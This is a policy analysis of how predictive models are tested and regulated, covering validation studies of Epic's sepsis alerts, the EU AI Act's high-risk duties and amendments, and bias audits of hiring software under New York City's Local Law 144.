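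Patel and colleagues combined the 22 published studies that tested Epic's models. The first sepsis model had a pooled AUC of 0.65. Two other models, which predict readmission and death, also did worse than Epic's reported ranges, while a model that predicts sudden deterioration roughly matched Epic's figure (0.79 against 0.80). The sepsis average covers 11 sites, but it is less general than that number suggests, because nine of them come from a single study of one hospital network and the other two are both from the University of Michigan. The differences between sites are more informative than the average. Within that network, the same model had an AUC of 0.54 at one hospital and 0.72 at another.

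Hospitals kept using the first version despite all this. Harris Health, a public hospital system in Houston, turned it on in December 2022, about 18 months after the Michigan study appeared. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits there in 2023. The alert caught 14.7% of cases in the six hours before sepsis began, and the median warning time was zero minutes. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the first version. A bad result at one hospital doesn't oblige any other hospital to act, and there was no recall.

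### Version 2 and the work it moves to hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022. It was trained to predict sepsis under Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both signs of a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

The bigger change for oversight is that a hospital can now train the model on its own patients. Dutta and colleagues describe how this worked at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Epic chose the type of model, the inputs and the training settings. The hospital group matched each input to the right field in its records and trained the model on about 250,000 past visits. It then ran the model for almost six months, storing the scores without showing them to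 clinicians, before deciding whether to use it.

In this arrangement, the hospital does part of the developer's work of collecting data and building the model, so it can also make a developer's mistakes. For example, if someone matches the model's temperature input to the wrong field, the error is only in that hospital's copy, and Epic's tests won't reveal it. Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for local training, according to Patel and colleagues. A hospital with 10,000 visits a year would need three and a half years of records, and the oldest might reflect treatment habits that its doctors have since dropped.

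*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of version 2 so far. It covered 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Patients with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
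|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, including on scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Still, at least 74% of alerts were false at each site. The sepsis rates in the table leave out patients who met the definition in their first hour, before staff had the result of a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, and the model can't help those patients.

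It is unclear how much the local training contributed, because Wong and colleagues had no copy without it to compare with. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the general version at three hospitals near Boston and found an AUC of 0.86, within the range of the locally trained copies. The patients were different, so this doesn't show that local training is useless, but hospitals do a lot of work for a benefit these studies don't measure.

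### Why the vendor's test can't settle the matter

MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are right from the sensitivity, the prevalence (the share of patients who have sepsis), and the specificity (the share of patients without sepsis for whom the model doesn't issue an alert).

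Share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A hypothetical model has 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity and is used in a hospital where 5% of patients have sepsis. Out of 10,000 patients, 500 have sepsis and the model flags 400 of them. It also flags 15% of the other 9,500, which is 1,425 people, so 400 of its 1,825 alerts are correct, or about 22%. In a second hospital, only 2% of patients have sepsis. Out of 10,000 patients there, the model flags 160 of the 200 who have it and 1,470 of the 9,800 who don't, so only about 10% of its alerts are correct. The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both hospitals, but staff in the second respond to about nine false alarms for every correct alert, compared with between three and four in the first.

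Even if a vendor publishes the model's sensitivity and specificity, a hospital can't rely on them to work out the share of correct alerts from its own sepsis rate, because both numbers vary between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from these patients' other illnesses. If a cancer hospital had the same 5% sepsis rate as the first hospital but a specificity of 70%, the model would flag 2,850 people without sepsis, and the share of correct alerts would be 12% instead of 22%.

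The threshold doesn't transfer between hospitals either. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

Even within one hospital, the model's measured performance depends on the test method. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores had an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues changed the unit of analysis instead. They got an AUC of 0.86 with the usual method, which takes each patient's highest score. When they checked at each hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one, rather than six. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift, although its results depend on the choice of time window. A hospital needs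 to know which method produced its results before comparing them with the vendor's.

Testing also gets harder once the alerts are on, so the best time for a clean test is before the first alert goes out. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which can turn a patient with doubtful sepsis into a recorded case and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the switch to version 2. But the four systems had already been using version 1 alerts, so this compared two sets of alerts. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

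### How many hospitals test

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals each year about their technology. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, published the 2023 and 2024 results in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their record system. The table covers only those hospitals, which were asked what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data.

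| | 2023: at least a few models | 2023: most or all models | 2024: at least a few models | 2024: most or all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | not asked | not asked | 79% | 58% |

Press reports of the 2023 survey gave much lower figures. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that a study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota found that 61% of hospitals tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Nong and colleagues probably counted a hospital as testing only if it tested most or all of its models, which would explain the difference. Their figures are close to ONC's for that group, and three researchers from the overlapping teams used the same cut-off in a later paper, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With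 Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025). The stricter count is more useful here because the 80% would include a hospital that had tested its appointment scheduler but not its sepsis alert.

The survey doesn't measure the quality of the tests. One person answers for each hospital, usually the chief information officer, and a quick look at 200 records counts the same as a six-month silent trial. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had evaluated them for bias. That leaves about 3% who said their hospital had evaluated none for accuracy, so most of the hospitals that didn't report accuracy testing had a respondent who didn't know.

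ONC also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models, and 74% of hospitals named more than one body. The most common were a dedicated AI committee (66%) and the heads of departments (60%). ONC compares this to banking, where frontline staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. That works when each has a separate job. If the committee and the department each assume the other is watching the alerts, the alerts may get less oversight than if one body were accountable.

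### Who should do the testing?

The vendor knows the model best and can fix it. It can also spread the cost of a good test over hundreds of customers and compare hospitals in a way no single customer can. Epic's record on version 1 is a reason not to rely on its figures alone, but its record on version 2 is better. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 at theirs. However, even an honest and competent vendor test measures the model's performance only at the hospitals in the test.

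Hospitals have the patients, choose the alert threshold and decide what a nurse does when an alert appears, but many lack the staff to test the model. Nong and colleagues suggest several reasons why hospitals skip testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill and the belief that nobody requires it. The gap between rich and poor hospitals also appears to be growing. According to ONC, the share of hospitals in multi-hospital systems that tested most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 66% in 2023 to 76% in 2024, while the share among independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%.

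Money and training wouldn't fully solve this, because a small hospital may not have enough patients for a useful test. Suppose it has 2,000 stays a year and 3% of them, or 60, involve sepsis. If the alert catches 36 of those cases, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 72%, so the hospital still wouldn't know whether the alert misses just over a quarter of its sepsis patients or about half.

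The vendor should probably supply the testing software and the statisticians, while each hospital supplies its data, chooses its threshold and keeps the power to turn the alert off. Small hospitals with similar patients could pool their results. Because the vendor would be helping to evaluate its own product, each site's results should be public, including those from hospitals that tried the model silently and decided not to use it. Hospitals should run the silent trial even if the vendor's figures are excellent, since Michigan and MetroHealth got quite different results from the same product.

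## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

No law made either Epic or the hospitals responsible for testing the sepsis model on local patients. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is meant to close such gaps. It assigns duties to each organisation that sells or uses a high-risk AI system, according to the organisation's legal role.

Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups named after annexes to the Act. An Annex I system is either a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, or such a product itself, such as some medical software. An Annex III system is high-risk because its purpose is among the uses the annex lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European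 Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives the example of credit scoring that denies people a loan, so the bank's loan model would be high-risk in Europe. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately.

### Duties from design to use

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Once the system is in use, the provider must repeat this process with the evidence it has collected.

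Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before it goes on sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance, like the pass mark in the bank's plan. But the provider chooses the thresholds, so it could set ones that are easy to pass.

Articles 10 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. The last column of the table applies each of them to a credit score.

| Article | What the provider must do | Example for a credit score |
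|---|---|---|
| 10: data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases and gaps | Find out whether rejected applicants are missing from the records |
| 11: documentation | Write a technical file before sale and keep it up to date | Record why the model predicts missed payments instead of final losses |
| 12: logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Store each score with the date and model version |
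| 13: instructions | Tell deployers the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | State the error rate for self-employed applicants |
| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Let the loan officer reject a recommendation |
| 15: accuracy and security | Keep the system accurate and resistant to errors and attacks | Detect monthly income in a field meant for yearly income |

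The data requirement can conflict with privacy law. To check whether its score disadvantages an ethnic group, a provider needs to know the ethnicity of some applicants, and EU law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a, added in 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, is not enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Deployers may do the same under similar conditions, but Article 4a doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

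Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment under Article 43, the Act's main check. The provider shows that the system meets the requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe. Providers of most Annex III systems must also register them in an EU database.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring. After selling a system, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, following a plan in the technical file. This could catch gradual declines in performance that incident reports miss. But most of the data is on the deployers' computers, so the provider needs their help to get it.

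Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a likely link to the system, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of infrastructure.

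Including fundamental rights makes this list broader than the American one for medical devices, since a discriminatory credit score can be a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. Such discrimination may also be harder to detect, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and usually can't tell whether the system would have treated a similar applicant of another sex or age differently.

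### Most providers assess themselves

In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It reviews its own quality system, technical file and development process, then signs the declaration. A company can therefore start selling a credit-scoring system before any outsider has examined it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which the Act can require an outside assessor.

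Even in biometrics, a provider that fully applies the official technical standards can choose to assess itself. Those standards aren't ready, so biometrics providers currently need an outside assessor. Finishing the standards would make the rules clearer but would also remove some independent checks. For Annex I products, the AI requirements become part of the product's existing safety assessment, which often involves an outside body, although some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow approved standards.

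Providers also first decide whether the Act's high-risk rules apply at all. A system with an Annex III use is exempt if the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. A credit-scoring system can't be exempted this way, because systems that profile people always count as high-risk. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and an authority can overrule the decision later. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on classification. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, note that these are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. Horion, a commentator quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, thinks that leaving this decision to providers "significantly raises the stakes" for them, partly because it also affects companies that later modify or rebrand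 the system.

This is a weaker check than the FDA's review of medical devices before sale. The EU has a practical reason for its approach, since authorities would struggle to inspect every hiring and exam-marking system in Europe in advance. They can also demand the provider's signed file after a complaint, and if the company lied in it, the file is evidence against the company. But this deters careless providers only if authorities ask for the files and have staff who can understand them.

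### Importers, distributors and deployers

An importer brings a system into the EU under the name of a company based elsewhere. Article 23 requires it to verify that the provider has done the conformity assessment, written the technical file and attached the CE mark. A distributor passes on a system already on the market, and under Article 24 it must check for the mark, the declaration of conformity and the instructions. Both must hold back a system if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. Neither has to test the system, so they would probably miss a flawed model if its paperwork was in order.

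The deployer has more to do, because it decides how the system affects people. Under Article 26, a bank that uses a credit score must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- give the job of human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
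- monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities;
- tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

Banks already have to follow financial rules on internal governance, and complying with those rules counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty.

Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The bank would have to describe who is affected, how often it will use the system, what harm could result, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. It would then send the results to the national authority. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026),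 the Commission has published a draft template and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version.

### When another company becomes the provider

These roles can change after the first sale. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's consolidated version of the law, gives three ways in which another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

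- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

For example, a company might build a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general-purpose chatbot. The tool is high-risk even though the chatbot wasn't, and the company becomes the tool's provider.

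Substantial modification is much harder to recognise than rebranding. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

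This works much like the FDA's predetermined change control plan, except that the provider of a credit-scoring system both writes the plan and decides whether it is good enough. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, which determines who must reassess the system later. A vendor that describes almost any retraining as "planned" could save its customers a lot of work, but the plan would then provide little protection.

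Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of the candidates. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the retailer would be making a substantial modification if it only extended the system to all its vacancies, retrained it each year on the same kind of data, or lowered the score needed to reach the shortlist. The last change raises the same problem as moving the bank's cut-off. In June 2026 the Commission was still working on guidelines for substantial modification.

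Once another company takes over as provider of a system, the original provider loses that role but must still help the new one. The 2026 amendment specifies that it must supply adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing, where the new provider needs them. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating from the start that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

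A company that supplies a model, tool or service for somebody else's high-risk system must have a written agreement with that system's provider, setting out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The supplier doesn't have to put the component through its own conformity assessment. Suppliers that release components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the agreement requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary standard terms for these agreements.

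The amendment also made the original provider and the supplier liable to fines for breaching these duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Before the change, a company had less leverage over a supplier that failed to provide documents.

### A bank that retrains and resells a credit score

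Suppose a software vendor starts selling a credit-scoring system in 2028, after the high-risk rules begin to apply. The system includes another company's payslip reader, which extracts applicants' incomes from scanned documents. A bank buys the system, retrains it and sells it to a smaller lender.

At first the vendor is the provider. It manages the risks, tests the complete system, assesses conformity and monitors performance. The payslip company has a written agreement with the vendor. The bank is a deployer, so it has to assess the effect on fundamental rights, train its loan officers and keep the logs. If the bank resold the system under the vendor's name, it would also be a distributor and have to check the CE mark and the documents.

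The bank then retrains the system on its own customers. This may change the bank's role, depending on the vendor's original assessment. Suppose the vendor tested the system on past borrowers who had repaid their loans, and the system would have refused 8% of them. The vendor's plan allows customers to retrain the system as long as this figure stays at or below 10% for every age group. If the bank's version refuses 9% of such borrowers under 25 and no more than that in any other age group, the change is within the plan and the vendor remains the provider. If the figure for borrowers under 25 is 14%, the bank has probably made a substantial modification, which would make it the provider of its own version even if it never intends to sell it.

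The bank now needs a new conformity assessment, and most of the information for it is in the vendor's files. The vendor has to hand over the relevant documentation and describe known faults. The vendor probably can't rely on the exemption for providers that forbid high-risk use, because its system was high-risk from the start. The bank also needs a written agreement with the payslip company, which may never have dealt with the bank.

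Finally, the bank sells the system under its own name, which would make it the provider even if it had never retrained the model. The Act allows a contract to divide the obligations differently, so the bank could pay the vendor to keep running the tests. The smaller lender is a deployer and has to do its own fundamental rights assessment, although it can reuse an earlier one for a similar case.

| | Vendor | Payslip company | Bank | Smaller lender |
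|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank uses the system as sold | Provider, with all the provider's duties | Agreement with the vendor | Deployer | Not involved |
| Bank retrains it beyond the plan | Helps the bank; still the provider for its other customers | Agreements with the vendor and the bank | Provider of its own version, and deployer | Not involved |
| Bank sells it under its own name | Same as above | Same as above | Provider for each copy it sells, and deployer of its own | Deployer |

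Suppose the smaller lender discovers on 1 March that the system is rejecting women on maternity leave, because the payslip reader treats maternity pay as a permanent pay cut. This probably breaks EU law on equal treatment, which would make it a serious incident. The lender tells the bank the same day, and the bank must report it by 16 March at the latest. The bank did not build the payslip reader, so how quickly it can explain the fault may depend on its agreement with the company that did.

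The vendor's other customers use the same payslip reader and may be rejecting women for the same reason. Article 73 requires the bank to tell the authority, but it doesn't require the bank to tell the vendor. Schnurr found that the Act doesn't appear to require even a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider it has done so. The payslip company or the authority could pass on the warning, but the vendor's other customers shouldn't have to depend on that.

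### Why the rules start in December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Secondary accounts give different dates for its adoption. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

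The EU says it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The standards matter because the Act's wording is very general. For example, Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data, but a bank with few customers under 25 can't tell from this how many of them its data must include. A harmonised standard is a technical document from a European standards body that describes how to meet such a requirement. Once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers.

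The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, describes the delays in developing the standards. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, while the rest were still in development. This standard can help a company organise its work, but the company will need the others to know what counts as adequate data or accuracy.

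The amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a template for post-market monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. If it takes until then, providers of Annex III systems will have only three months to apply the guidance before the rules start.

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, are in a different chapter, so they formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But both articles concern only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the article that defines most of those systems. In practice, Articles 72 and 73 probably don't cover any systems yet.

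The main high-risk rules therefore have no enforcement record, so any claim about how well they work is a prediction. No company has had to defend a conformity assessment of a credit-scoring system under them, and no court has ruled on what counts as a substantial modification.

Many older systems may never have to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private companies have no such deadline. This gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major improvements. Credit scores are prone to drift, so discouraging improvements to them is close to the opposite of what lifecycle oversight is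 supposed to achieve.

### Do fixed roles make the duties enforceable?

The best argument for the Act's approach is that an authority can act without first working out who caused a problem. If a credit score appears to discriminate, the authority can ask the company named on the product for its technical file. A missing file is itself a breach. Rejected applicants can complain to the authority and ask for an explanation of the decision, as Eduverse notes, so some cases will reach the authorities even if companies don't report problems.

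Under the Act, the provider of a model like Epic's sepsis model would have to monitor its performance across hospitals instead of leaving each hospital to discover the same weakness. The rules could also work for version 2, which hospitals train on their own patients. Because Epic designed the product to be trained locally, Epic could include that training in the original assessment and remain the provider. A hospital that went beyond Epic's instructions might become the provider of its own copy.

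This is less convincing when a system's use changes gradually. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Personnel staff first use it to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates. At some point the company may have become the provider of a high-risk hiring system, although no manager decided to build one. The vendor is unlikely to notice, since it can't follow how each customer uses the product.

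Risks can also arise between systems from different providers. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate surgical risk and another to monitor patients afterwards. The second system bases its alarms partly on the first one's risk scores. The first provider recalibrates its model, as its plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the monitoring system was built for the old scores, so its alarms may get worse. Neither provider has made a substantial modification, and each could show that it followed its plan.

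Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification. This seems worth the extra work for systems that change often. It would address the case of a vendor that makes ten minor changes in a year, but probably not the case of the two hospital systems, because each provider would still check only its own product.

Deployers also lack much of the information they need. The bank in the example has to predict how the credit score could harm people, but as a deployer it is entitled to the instructions, not the technical file. The 2026 amendment made explicit the right to learn about known failures and get access for testing, but only companies that have become providers have that right. So the bank can demand more information after putting its name on the system than when deciding whether the system is safe to use. Deployers should also get a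 list of known failures. Providers have legitimate trade secrets, but such a list would rarely reveal how a model works.

Businesses have mostly complained about the cost. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports relief among banks at the later deadline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real". The EU itself accepts that the burden has been heavier than expected, though it blames the late standards and authorities and doesn't put a figure on the extra cost. Schnurr also warns against defining substantial modification so broadly that companies stop improving their systems. (His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have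 an interest in lighter rules, but it also warns against exemptions that are too generous.)

Some of this cost is hard to object to. A lender that can't say what data its model learned from, or how often it wrongly refuses people, shouldn't use the model to decide on loans. But money spent guessing what the law requires protects nobody, and good standards would reduce that spending. Small providers also pay more per customer, because much of the work is the same however many customers they have. If an assessment costs €100,000, a vendor with 500 customers pays €200 per customer, and a vendor with two pays €50,000. The amendment lets smaller companies use a simplified form for the technical file and lets many of them simplify parts of their quality system.

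A delay was probably reasonable because the standards were missing. The permanent exemption for older private systems is harder to defend, because a rejected applicant is no better off if the vendor first sold the system in November 2027. A final deadline like the one for public authorities would give vendors time to adapt without rewarding them for leaving an old system unchanged.

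## Hiring software under New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain hiring software must have it audited for bias once a year and publish the results. The law is much narrower than the EU's AI Act, which gives duties to every company that sells or uses a high-risk system. Local Law 144 puts no duties on the vendor that designed the software and doesn't require anyone to monitor the software between audits.

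### What the employer has to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning or similar methods to give each candidate a score, ranking or other simple output. According to AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an unofficial copy of the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. The law doesn't apply if a recruiter treats the software's ranking as one of several equally important factors.

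An employer that uses a covered tool must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias at least once a year;
- post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website, and leave it there for six months after last using the tool;
- notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it.

The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by system, applicant or job advert, so nobody can be sure what a breach would cost.

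The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability.

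American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can publish it and keep using the software, although an applicant could use the figure as evidence in a lawsuit under other laws.

If the software scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object in *Auditing the Audits* that employers set their own cut-offs, which can be far from the median. For example, if 50 out of 100 men and 50 out of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But the employer may interview only the top 20 candidates. If 16 of them are men, the ratio for women at that cut-off is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25.

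### Who holds the data and who decides whether the law applies

The employer hires and pays the auditor but often needs the vendor's help to get the data. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners working under the law. One auditor described getting vendors to cooperate as one of the biggest obstacles to complying, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers. The city put the duty on employers mainly because it has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

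Several employers can share one audit of the same tool. Each must give the auditor its own past data if it has any, according to the notice adopting the rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP 2023). Pooling data helps small employers, whose own records may be too few for a useful test. But as with Epic's sepsis model, a good average can hide a bad result at one site. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

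The rules bar auditors who helped build, sell or use the tool, or who work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or vendor. But auditors still mostly decide for themselves how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another had a client that lacked data on gender and assumed half its applicants were women.

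The employer also decides whether the law applies to it, which depends on how much weight it gives the software's score. Two companies using identical software can therefore reach different answers. During the drafting, vendors lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups warned that this condition would let employers declare themselves exempt, but the city kept it.

### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

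Wright and colleagues tested how easily a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct mistakes. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with job openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

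The students had no way to find out which employers were using covered tools, so the 18 audits don't establish that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers were using such tools, but 6% if 300 were. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and give seven possible explanations for a missing document. The right-hand column shows how the city's rules apply to each.

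| Why the students found nothing | Would this break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to avoid lawsuits | Yes, if it is using the tool |
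| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. They may well have been right, but an outsider can't check without seeing how their recruiters use the software. The study's sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that arrive only after someone applies.

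### What the published audits are worth

Almost all of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. This is only limited reassurance, because employers with bad results have a reason to hide them. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the study began, one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

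Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because one report can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to include an audit in the 53%.

A bigger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 100 applicants in the earlier example didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 60 out of 300, or 20%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. If the software selected them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.07. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have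 been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the other applicants, the share was 28%.

Some audits contained almost no information about the software. The rules allow test data when an employer has too little real data, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the candidates' scores. Random scores will usually give every group a similar selection rate, however biased the real tool is. The rules also allowed many of the other weaknesses, so an employer could follow the law and still learn very little about its tool.

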